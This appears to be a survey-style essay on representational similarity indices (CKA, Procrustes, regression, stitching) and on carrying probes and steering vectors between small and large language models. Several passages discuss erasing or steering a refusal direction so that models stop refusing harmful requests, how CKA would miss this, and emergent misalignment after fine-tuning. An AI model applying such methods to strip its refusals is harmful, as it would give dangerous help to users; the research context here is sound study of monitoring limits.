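Suppose a language model's layer has two directions. The first depends on the language of a request and has a variance of 100. The second depends on whether the request is harmful and has a variance of 1. Deleting the second direction gives a new layer, and its CKA with the original is

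100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The Procrustes cosine uses the variances themselves instead of their squares, so it is 100 / (√101 × √100) ≈ 0.995.

The next layer may still depend entirely on the direction we deleted. Activations along the first direction are typically only ten times as large as those along the second, so a weight ten times as large on the second makes up for the difference. The next layer can also give the first direction a weight of zero and base refusals on the second alone. Deleting the second direction then leaves the layer unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, yet CKA falls by only 0.00005.

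The same calculation works for any layer. If the deleted direction accounts for a share p of the variance and the layer has effective dimension γ, the CKA between the original representation and the one with the direction deleted is √(1 − γp²), and their Procrustes cosine is √(1 − p).

| Share of variance deleted | CKA, effective dimension 10 | CKA, effective dimension 100 | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
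| 0.1% | 0.999995 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 |
| 1% | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.987 | 0.866 | 0.975 |

CKA falls less than the Procrustes cosine when the direction's share is below 1/γ, and more when the share is above 1/γ. The table also applies to a small network that lacks one direction of a larger network but otherwise matches it.

Many weak directions can together hold much of the variance and still barely affect CKA. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred directions with a variance of 1 each. Deleting the weak directions removes half of the total variance. The Procrustes cosine between the original layer and the reduced one is 0.71, but their CKA is 0.995.

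### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this effect in trained networks. They treated a similarity index like a statistical test, which should be sensitive to differences that affect what a network can do and specific enough to ignore other differences. They compared CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance.

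A test of specificity used pairs of BERT base models, language models with 12 layers of 768 neurons, that differed only in their random seed. Such networks behave much alike, so a layer should be close to its counterpart in the other network. Under PWCCA, however, the seventh layer was further from its counterpart than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the seventh layer closer to its counterpart than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five positions apart.

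To test the sensitivity of similarity measures, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest. They measured the loss of information with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations to judge whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity score by more than a change of random seed did. The table shows when deletions became detectable in the last layer, where the probe started at 80% accuracy and guessing gives 50%.

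| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Measured by CKA, a layer reduced to about 23 of its 768 directions was no further from the original than the same layer of a network trained from a different seed. Of the three indices, CKA is the least sensitive to such a reduction and PWCCA the most, which matches their formulas. PWCCA weights a direction roughly by the size of its activations, Procrustes by the square of that size, and CKA by its fourth power.

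### Scores compared with behaviour

These two tests depend on the intuition that random seeds don't matter and principal components do, so Ding and colleagues also compared the scores with measured behaviour. They took the representation with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, then computed every other representation's distance from it and difference in accuracy. A good index should rank the representations in nearly the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

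| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT base | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT base | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT base | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds, BERT medium | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
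| Both seeds, BERT medium | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the layers varied and worst when the deleted components varied. Procrustes was rarely far behind the best measure and had the highest average on the language tasks, 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. These averages are close, and later benchmarks have ranked many more indices. On image networks, Procrustes and CKA were about equal, and PWCCA could not be computed because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

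The fourth row is the most relevant to hidden differences. Other researchers had fine-tuned one BERT model a hundred times, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The hundred models did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. On pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on ordinary sentences, and the distances between models still predicted part of this variation. CKA predicted it worst, and the differences between the three indices were statistically significant for most layers. Some of the variation between seeds that counted against PWCCA in the specificity test therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

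None of the indices did well in the last two rows, or when Ding and colleagues compared a hundred image classifiers on corrupted images. In that comparison the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. The researchers suggest that accuracy varied less in these cases, and that differences caused by pretraining and by fine-tuning are hard to capture together. The method also treats two models as identical if they make equally many mistakes on different inputs, because it compares only their accuracy. Every comparison was between networks of one architecture. The study included BERT models of two sizes but never compared one size with the other, so the correlations don't show how well a score tracks behaviour across widths.

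### Raising the score directly

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a table of random numbers and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a recording of brain activity, stopping when the score was close to 1. Along the way, they trained linear classifiers on the table to find out what information it contained.

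The recordings came from five experiments with monkeys. In two of them, the monkeys saw moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to attend to the colour or the motion. A classifier trained on the recorded neurons could tell which cue the monkey had received. For one of these recordings, from an area that helps to control eye movements, the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 without matching the recorded neurons on this test. The same was true of linear regression without regularization or cross-validation.

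The score at which the information appeared varied with the measure and the dataset. Cloos and colleagues found that, for the other cue experiment, the score at which a classifier could recover 90% of the information in the recording ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. An angular Procrustes score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had to exceed about 0.5 for this experiment and about 0.8 for the eye-movement area.

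To find out why, Cloos and colleagues tracked how well the artificial data reproduced each principal component of the recording. The largest component always appeared first. When they built a target with two equally strong components, the data reproduced both at about the same score under every measure. As they weakened the second component, the data reproduced it only at much higher scores under CKA and linear regression, but still at a low score under Procrustes. Real recordings behaved the same way. Random data with the same variances gave nearly the same curves, so the variances alone explained most of the pattern.

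They also derived how the scores change when noise of equal variance replaces a component. CKA falls by about the component's squared eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the squared eigenvalues, while the Procrustes cosine falls by the component's share of the variance. In the two-direction example, the scores would be about 0.9999 and 0.990, twice as far from 1 as after deletion. Measurements on all five recordings followed these predictions. Converting a score into an angle between 0 and 90 degrees makes small departures from 1 easier to see. The deletion scores, a CKA of 0.99995 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.995, become 0.6 and 5.7 degrees.

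These results show what a high score permits, but not that trained networks reach high scores in the same way. Gradient ascent on the score is an unusual way to produce a representation, and Cloos and colleagues note that the order in which components appear may partly reflect the optimization method. Training on a task can lead a network to encode the relevant variables for reasons other than raising the score.

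### How close to 1 is close enough?

By optimizing two measures at once, Cloos and colleagues also found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA for the recording they tested, but a high CKA didn't guarantee a high Procrustes score. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, a mathematical study of when networks must resemble each other, prove that a CKA sufficiently close to 1 does guarantee a good Procrustes fit. If we divide their bound by the total variance of the wider layer, the share of variance that the best rotation and uniform scaling leave unexplained is at most

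√(2r(1 − CKA) / γ)

where γ is the effective dimension of the wider layer and r is at most the sum of the two widths. For widths of 768 and 4,096, an effective dimension of 100 and more than 5,000 inputs, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that the unexplained share is below 99%. Guaranteeing that it is below 10% takes a CKA of about 0.9999.

This is a worst case, and most pairs of networks will fit better, but a pair can come close to it. In the earlier example, with one strong direction and a hundred weak ones, the formula gives at most 50.3% of the variance unexplained after the deletion, and the actual figure is 50.0%.

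### When small directions are noise

There may be good reason for an index to give little weight to small directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that the principal components shared by networks with different seeds were the largest ones, and Morcos and colleagues concluded that many of the less stable directions were noise. Ding and colleagues similarly suggest that PWCCA has poor specificity because random starting weights mostly affect the unimportant components, to which CCA-based indices give too much weight. On this view, CKA can find corresponding layers because it gives little weight to small directions.

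Some of the evidence above supports this reply. Ding and colleagues found that deleting the smallest 55% of the components in BERT's last layer lowered probe accuracy by five points. When Cloos and colleagues removed the smallest components from one of the brain recordings, classifiers identified the cue slightly better.

But this argument is stronger for brains than for artificial networks. A recorded neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same picture, so low-variance directions contain measurement error. An artificial network without deliberate randomness produces the same activations for the same input every time. A low-variance direction in such a network can be noise only in the sense that it depends on the random seed or that later layers don't use it. Variance alone doesn't show whether either is true, as the hundred fine-tuned BERT models illustrate. Those models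 differed only because of the seed, yet the differences affected what they got wrong.

Researchers can compare networks trained with different seeds to see whether a low-variance direction recurs, and they can delete the direction and run the rest of the network to see whether the output changes. If it doesn't recur and deleting it doesn't change the output, CKA misses little by giving it almost no weight. If the output changes, the direction matters despite its low variance.

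### Has anyone seen this happen with refusal?

Directions with a small share of the variance may matter for safety. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports, in its summary of earlier work, that Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that causally influences whether language models refuse harmful requests. The direction lies in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a Transformer adds its output. One direction among thousands could account for little of the variance, so a model might lose its ability to refuse while its CKA with the original stayed close to 1.

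A search of recent preprints found no experiment that measured this, though one may exist. The closest studies each provide only part of the evidence. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined five models before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. The probability that a model would open its answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The study tracked particular directions related to harmfulness but didn't report a similarity index for whole layers.

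Two other studies report CKA but don't examine safety, so they don't show how it would respond if refusal changed. In *SliceFine* (2025), CKA between a model's layers before and after narrow fine-tuning stayed high for two tasks that required judging whether two texts had the same meaning. It fell, mostly in the upper layers, for sentiment and for judging whether a sentence was grammatical. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in the later layers, across four models of different depths.

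*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back. The models' internal representations drifted throughout, in an oscillating pattern that didn't depend on whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. But the study also found that the behaviour was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, so it may be too unstable for any similarity index to track.

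A measure aimed at refusal does respond to safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) identified the set of components that supports refusal in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and followed it through several stages of safety training. The overlap between the original set and the later sets, which is the number of shared components divided by the number in either set, was about 0.60. This figure can't be compared with a CKA score, because the overlap of two sets of components and the similarity of two layers are on different scales.

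Without a measurement, the deletion formula can still predict how much erasing the refusal direction would lower CKA, but the prediction depends heavily on the prompts. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie a fixed distance d apart along the refusal direction. If a fraction q of the prompts is harmful, the variance along the direction is q(1 − q)d², which is 0.25d² when half of the prompts are harmful and about 0.01d² when one in a hundred is. If the direction holds 1% of the variance in the balanced set and the layer has an effective dimension of 100, erasing it would lower CKA to 0.995 with balanced prompts but only to 0.99999 with one harmful prompt in a hundred. With no harmful prompts, no index could detect the loss.

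A fine-tune would also change other things, which might lower the score for reasons unrelated to refusal. To test the prediction, researchers could compute CKA on balanced prompts before and after a harmful fine-tune and report it with the refusal rate. When comparing a small model with a large one, they would do better to measure the refusal direction separately, because a score for the whole layer may not reflect it.

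### Low scores between networks that compute the same function

Linear CKA can also be arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute exactly the same function from the same two features, as Yamins and Nayebi prove.

In their construction, the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has M copies of a neuron that computes the first feature and one neuron that computes the second. Network B has one neuron for the first feature and M copies for the second. The copies split their feature's outgoing weight, as in the earlier examples of duplication. Duplicating a neuron multiplies its feature's contribution to the Gram matrix by M, which gives

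CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

The score is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. For M copies, the Procrustes cosine is 2√M/(M + 1), which falls more slowly, to 0.57 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred. CCA gives 1 in every case, because an invertible linear map turns one layer into the other.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that "low raw CKA by itself proves little". They propose merging duplicate features and setting all features to the same scale before computing the index. The corrected CKA is then 1 for two linearly equivalent networks that meet certain conditions, chiefly that the task uses their neurons' nonlinear responses. Duplicates are easy to identify in a constructed example but harder to identify in a trained network, where neurons are rarely exact copies. Setting the scales equal also brings back the problem of noise, because an unimportant feature then counts as much as any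 other.

Duplication is one of many ways to change a network's hidden activations without changing its output, a freedom that Braun and colleagues fully analysed for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, and multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since Q⁻¹Q cancels, but Q can stretch the hidden activations by any amount. If one network's Q makes the first feature ten times as large and the other's makes the second feature ten times as large, the CKA between them is again 0.02.

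They then changed the networks' weights at random while keeping the output correct. With no other constraint, the RSA correlation between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise constrained the geometry.

Two kinds of solution did have a fixed geometry. The first kind best withstands noise in the weights and minimizes the total size of the hidden activations and output weights. The second minimizes the total size of the two weight matrices. Each kind has its own Gram matrix, generally different from the other's, so RSA between a network of the first kind and one of the second is stable but below 1, even if both compute the same function.

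The first kind withstands noise best because the expected error grows with the sum of squared hidden activations plus the sum of squared output weights. Large activations amplify errors in the output weights, and large output weights amplify errors in the activations. In a linear version of Yamins and Nayebi's construction, a feature of unit size with an outgoing weight of 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to this sum when one neuron computes it, and M + 1/M when M copies compute it and split the outgoing weight equally. With ten copies of one feature and one of the other, the total is 12.1, compared with 4 when each feature has a single neuron. A network with such uneven duplication would be about three times as sensitive to weight noise, which is a reason to expect training that favours small weights to avoid extreme cases.

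Whether it avoids milder ones is less clear. Two copies are enough to lower CKA to 0.8, and a wide network has more room for copies than a narrow one. When a small and a large network have a low CKA, a linear map from one layer to the other can help show whether they differ only in the scale and number of copies of their features, because the map can undo both.

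## What does a linear map between a small and a large network show?

Duplication gave two networks that compute the same function a CKA of 0.02. A linear map can undo that duplication, which makes it useful for comparing layers of different widths. But a flexible map can also connect layers that have little in common, so researchers have to work out how much of a good fit is due to similarity between the networks and how much is due to the map's flexibility.

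### Fitting the map

Let X be the centred activation matrix of one layer, with p neurons, and Y that of the other, with q neurons, on the same inputs. Regression looks for a table of weights W, with p rows and q columns, that makes XW as close as possible to Y. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

The researcher chooses α, and the solution is W = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY. Each column of W predicts one neuron of Y, so the fit is q separate regressions with the same predictors.

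Along a principal component of X with eigenvalue λ, ridge regression keeps a share λ/(λ + α) of the unpenalized prediction. When α is tiny, it keeps nearly all of every component, and stretching X barely changes the fit. When α is much larger than every eigenvalue, W is close to XᵀY/α, where XᵀY is the matrix of inner products used to compute CKA, and the directions of large variance dominate. The choice of α therefore affects which layers count as the same.

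The usual score is R² on inputs that the fit did not use:

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared deviation of Y from its mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always predicting the mean, and negative for worse ones. With language models, holding out whole texts is safer than holding out single tokens, because neighbouring tokens have related activations.

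For the earlier networks A (activations u1 and u2) and B (3u1, u2 and u3), a penalty of α = 1 lowers R² from 1 to 0.87 when we predict A from B, and from 0.91 to 0.68 when we predict B from A. If we average the R² of B's three neurons instead of pooling their variance, the unpenalized 0.91 becomes 0.67, because u3, which cannot be predicted from A, now counts as much as 3u1. Pooled R² can be 0.99 even when the map misses a direction that holds 1% of the variance, and CKA can likewise be near 1 when such a direction is missing.

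### Why the two directions disagree

Linear predictions from 768 neurons vary in at most 768 directions. When the target layer has 4,096 neurons, R² therefore cannot exceed the share of the target's variance in its first 768 principal components. If the variance were spread evenly, this ceiling would be 768/4,096 ≈ 0.19. If the i-th component had a variance proportional to 1/i, it would be 0.81, even though the effective dimension would be only about 48. A map from the large network to the small one has no such ceiling.

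The reverse map also differs from the inverse of the forward map. If two neurons, one in each network, both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best prediction of either one is 0.8 times the other, whereas inverting the forward map would give 1.25 times for the reverse direction. Mapping a value to the other network and back therefore shrinks it to 0.64 of its size. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit the two maps separately for this reason, and note that the forward map has no inverse when the widths differ.

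An R² of 0.95 when predicting the small layer from the large one, and 0.60 in the other direction, would suggest that the large layer holds nearly everything the small one does and more. But a large layer can also predict better for reasons unrelated to the particular small network.

### Three million weights

A linear map between layers of width 768 and 4,096 has about 3.1 million weights in either direction, but overfitting depends on the number of predictors for each target neuron, which is 768 from small to large and 4,096 from large to small. Suppose the two layers are unrelated noise and the map is fitted on 10,000 inputs. On those inputs, the average R² equals the chance baseline of CCA, about 0.08 from small to large and 0.41 from large to small. On new inputs, an unpenalized fit predicts worse than the target's mean, with an R² of about −0.08 and −0.69 respectively if the noise is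 Gaussian. A well-chosen ridge penalty brings both of these values close to zero.

A rotation of the small layer into the space of the large one still has about 2.85 million free parameters. Procrustes is stricter than regression mainly because it cannot stretch the space, and only slightly because it has fewer parameters.

A regression without held-out data should be reported with its chance level, as an example from Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, shows. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions (2B and 9B) of Google's Gemma 2 language models. For each model, a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few feature vectors, had produced 16,384 of these vectors. The researchers predicted the 2B model's table of vectors from the 9B model's by least squares. The remaining error had a norm of about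 114, which they judged small because random tables gave much larger errors.

If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the norm of the whole 2B table is √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors, the width of the 9B model, would then leave an error of 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113 when fitting one table to an unrelated one. An error of 114 would therefore be about what chance predicts, and random tables would give larger errors only if their entries were larger. A chance-level error would be expected because two separately trained autoencoders number their features in no common order. The paper's steering experiments don't depend on this fit.

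Testing on held-out data removes the overfitting, but a layer with a high effective dimension still has an advantage. Suppose the inputs vary in 1,000 independent ways, all equally strongly, and each target neuron responds to a random mixture of them. A layer that records 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, will predict the target with a held-out R² of 0.05, and a layer that records 500 will reach 0.50. Neither layer resembles the target in any more specific way. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection to studies that rank networks by how well they predict brain recordings, because a high score may come from a network's effective dimension. If larger models have a higher effective dimension, they will better predict almost any target, including a small model's representations.

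An untrained layer can benefit in the same way. If a linear layer with random weights is at least as wide as its input, a regression can recover the input from it, and therefore any linear function of the input. The held-out R² for such a target is 1 although the layer has learned nothing. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, saw something like this among 19 vision models. On a set of images with conflicting cues, ridge regression did not noticeably separate trained from untrained models, while Procrustes clearly did.

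### Stitching two networks together

Regression scores how well a map reproduces activations. Stitching asks whether the rest of a network can work with the result. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer, and keep the early layers of one (the front) and the late layers of the other (the end).
2. Freeze the weights of both halves.
3. Insert a small map, usually linear, between them and train only this map.
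4. Measure how well the joined network performs, and compare it with the end network in its original form.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether the representations of two image networks are equivalent. Their maps were 1 × 1 convolutions, which apply the same linear map at every position of the image. They found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues, and separately Csiszárik and colleagues, used stitching to measure functional similarity. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), by Balogh and Jelasity, both groups found that networks trained on the same task in different settings could be joined with minimal loss of performance. This suggested that all successful networks arrive at functionally similar representations.

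Researchers train the map by direct matching or task-loss matching. Direct matching trains the map to reproduce the end network's own activations, as in regression, and uses the joined network's performance only as a test. Task-loss matching trains the map to make the joined network's final answers correct. Direct matching gives most weight to the directions of largest variance, so it can drop a weak direction that the end network depends on. Task-loss matching would keep that direction, but the map can produce activations that the end network does not normally produce.

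*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that training the map on the usual classification loss amounts to minimizing the information about the correct answer that a limited class of predictors can get from the end network's layer but not from the front network's. Activations affect this quantity only through the information they carry about the answer. The resulting score is the ratio of stitched to native accuracy, and it depends on which network is the front. If a network scores 90% by itself and 81% with another's early layers, the ratio is 0.9.

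### How stitching can succeed between different networks

A linear map can achieve a low task loss even if the two networks' representations agree on little more than the class of each image. Suppose there are ten classes, and weighted sums of the front network's neurons give ten numbers for each image, close to 1 for the correct class and close to 0 for the others. The map can multiply the end network's average activations for each class by that class's number and add up the results. It then sends every image of a ship to roughly the end network's average activations for ships, which the late layers will usually classify correctly.

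The output of such a map varies in at most ten directions, whatever the networks' widths. The two networks need not represent differences between individual ships in the same way. The front network may also have recognised ships by the water around them, while the end network learned to use their hulls. The map's success shows that the class is linearly decodable from the front layer, which a linear probe would have shown with less computation.

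Evidence from trained networks supports the same conclusion. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that standard stitching fails to distinguish networks that rely on different cues. It also describes a related failure, discovered by Smith and colleagues, in which the joined network can use a cue that neither network encountered in training, because the cue predicts the answer in the data used to fit the map. To test this, the researchers attached early layers trained on one ten-class image task to the late layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They conclude that the success of a joined network is a doubtful proxy for functional similarity. Their variant of stitching substantially reduced the problem, and in one of the comparisons direct matching gave the lowest similarity.

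Balogh and Jelasity also argue that a purely functional notion of similarity has significant drawbacks, and examine direct matching as an alternative. These drawbacks can also appear when comparing two layers of the same network. *Model Stitching* (2023) tested the hypothesis that each layer is interchangeable with a few of its neighbours at most, but found that stitching succeeded between layers much further apart. Stitching worked backwards but not forwards, which the study connects to image size, since shrinking an image loses information and enlarging it does not. Such an asymmetry may come from the shapes of the layers rather than from anything the networks learned.

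### Joining language models of different sizes

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), applied direct matching to three pairs of language models, each pair from one family. They trained a map from the small model to the large one together with a map back, using web text and adding a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. They matched a chosen layer of one model with the layer of the other that had the highest SVCCA score. The table gives each model's loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

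| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small front, large end | Large front, small end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models and take them as evidence that models of different sizes share features. They add that the weaker model limits the joined one. The table supports a more cautious reading, because no joined network does better than the small model alone, and most do clearly worse. Joining the early layers of the 2B Gemma to the late layers of the 9B model gives a loss 0.92 higher than the 9B model's. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then on a geometric average the joined model gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that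 the 9B model does.

Mapping activations to the other model and back raised the loss by less than 1% when starting from the small model, and by 1.4% to 13% when starting from the large one. The first result is weak evidence of similarity because the calculation never uses the large model's activations. Two maps that undo each other would preserve the small model's activations through the space of any wider network. The second result is more informative about the large model, because the information its late layers need has to fit into fewer dimensions.

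### Carrying features and probes

A map between two models can also transfer a single direction from one to the other. Chen and colleagues did this with three kinds of direction, starting with the features of sparse autoencoders. They mapped the large model's activations to the small model, applied the small model's autoencoder there, and mapped the reconstruction back. Without further training, the transferred features left 39% to 52% of the large model's variance unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% for the same autoencoders on their own models. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since the transferred features can span no more dimensions than the small model has.

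Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred consistently between the two GPT-2 models. Features that respond to meaning either transferred well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which a small model could not supply. However, their measure of transfer is a correlation, and another language model wrote the sentences used to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

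They next carried probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M and tested them on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. A probe trained on all of the smaller model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Without retraining, probes built from a few features also beat random features on most tasks. They did poorly on the tasks about programming code and language until the researchers retrained them on the larger model.

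### Carrying steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues built one for each of 20 European languages from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They gave the models 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. Without steering, at most 1% of the responses were in the target language. The table shows results for eight of the languages on Gemma 2 9B.

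| Language | Vector from the 9B model (%) | Vector carried from the 2B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 |
| Lithuanian | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model's native vectors succeeded 32% of the time and the carried vectors 22%, but hardly any single language is close to the average. For French and Italian, the carried vector did far better than the native one, which barely worked. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio of carried to native success at 1, so their summary counts both languages as perfect transfers, although the results may only show that the native vectors were bad.

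Transfer was better for languages that are more common in web text, probably because the researchers fitted the map on mostly English text, which does little to determine where the map sends directions for Greek or Czech. Vectors that steer the models to follow formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues conjecture a similar cause, since these vectors came from tokens that mark chat turns and the fitting text contained none.

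Bello and colleagues also tested refusal, which is more directly relevant to safety. They computed a vector from the difference between average activations on 128 ordinary instructions and on 128 harmful requests. They then transferred it from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model with a map fitted on ten million tokens, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. The transferred vector reduced refusals about as much as the 9B model's native vector, and a vector transferred from 9B to 2B also worked. Each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they also tested, the transferred and native vectors had highly correlated effects on the 9B model's preferences.

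*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between models using the vectors that score each possible next token, rather than activations. In most cases, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, once mapped, steered the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own did.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports the largest jump in model size. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that shortens the model's reasoning by discouraging it from rechecking its work, then used linear maps with an offset to transfer it to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters. The direction reduced token use by 30% to 35% on 400 mathematics problems at all four sizes. But Vitenko tuned its strength separately for each model, and accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

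These successes all come from pairs of networks from the same family, and Bello and colleagues don't establish how large the difference in size must be before the transfer fails. They also report that Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map, got mixed or negative results from linear maps.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

How we transfer a direction from model A to model B depends on its use. Suppose a probe in A computes a score as a weighted sum w·h_A of the activations h_A. To apply it in B, we predict A's activations from B's, h_A ≈ M h_B + b, and substitute. The score becomes (Mᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the probe for B is Mᵀw. A steering vector is a displacement of A's activations, so we multiply it by the matrix of the map from A to B.

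When a linear map stretches some directions more than others, the rules for mapping steering vectors and probes can give quite different directions. Suppose network A has neurons u1 and u2, and a second network has neurons 3u1 and u2. The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (3, 1) as a steering vector and (1/3, 1) as a probe, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The two rules agree when the map is a pure rotation.

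Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on three models from different families with 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters, so their experiments reveal more about differences in family than in size. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts to be transferred. On truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages measure different things, and a probe score near its maximum can hide a loss. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, more than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons.

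Using the wrong rule could ruin the transfer. A truthfulness probe transferred from Llama to Gemma kept 89% of its performance under the correct rule and 10% under the other. A truthfulness vector transferred from Gemma to Llama kept 62% of its steering effect under the correct rule but steered slightly in the wrong direction under the other. Orthogonal Procrustes transferred the truthfulness probes about as well as the ridge maps did, so transferring those probes did not require a map that can stretch the space.

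The fits were mediocre, with a held-out R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text and only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. R² averages over all directions, but a probe only requires the map to preserve one, so a probe can transfer despite a low R² or fail despite a high one. Sadeghi and Becker caution that part of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than the models.

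Controls matter as much as the scores. In a separate experiment within each model, Sadeghi and Becker steered the model towards answering "I don't know". This raised abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions that the model had been wrong and unsure about, but a random direction with the same effect on unrelated text also raised them by 1 to 9 points. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter design for transfer between models of different widths. It fits a Procrustes map on one set of words, steers towards words outside that set, and compares the result with steering by the receiving model's own vector, a random direction, and a map fitted on shuffled pairs of words. The shuffled map is the most useful of these controls because it is as flexible as the real map but is fitted without the correct word pairs.

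### Available, or used?

A carried probe uses the large model's activations to predict the score that the small model's probe would have given. If it works on held-out texts, the information behind that score is linearly available in the large model, at least for texts of that kind, though the model may not use it. If the concept depends on something as simple as the presence of certain words, the information may be available even without training, so a test for learning should also check that the same probe fails on an untrained copy of the large model.

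A steering vector that works after being carried into the large model supports a stronger claim, because the model's later layers must respond to it. But they might respond to a direction that the model seldom uses on its own. In two of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons, the sentiment vector carried into Gemma was no closer to Gemma's own vector than one computed from scrambled labels, yet it had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector.

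Within one model, too, the vector that best detects a concept may not be the one that best steers the model. Gemma's own steering vector for truthfulness changed the model's answers, but it ranked a true answer above a false one only 60% of the time, barely better than chance. The best truthfulness probes in the three models detected the concept almost perfectly but had only 21% to 64% of that vector's steering effect.

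A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the map can fail to carry over a concept that is available in both models. Greek did not transfer from the 2B to the 9B Gemma, although each model had its own vector that produced Greek at least 85% of the time.

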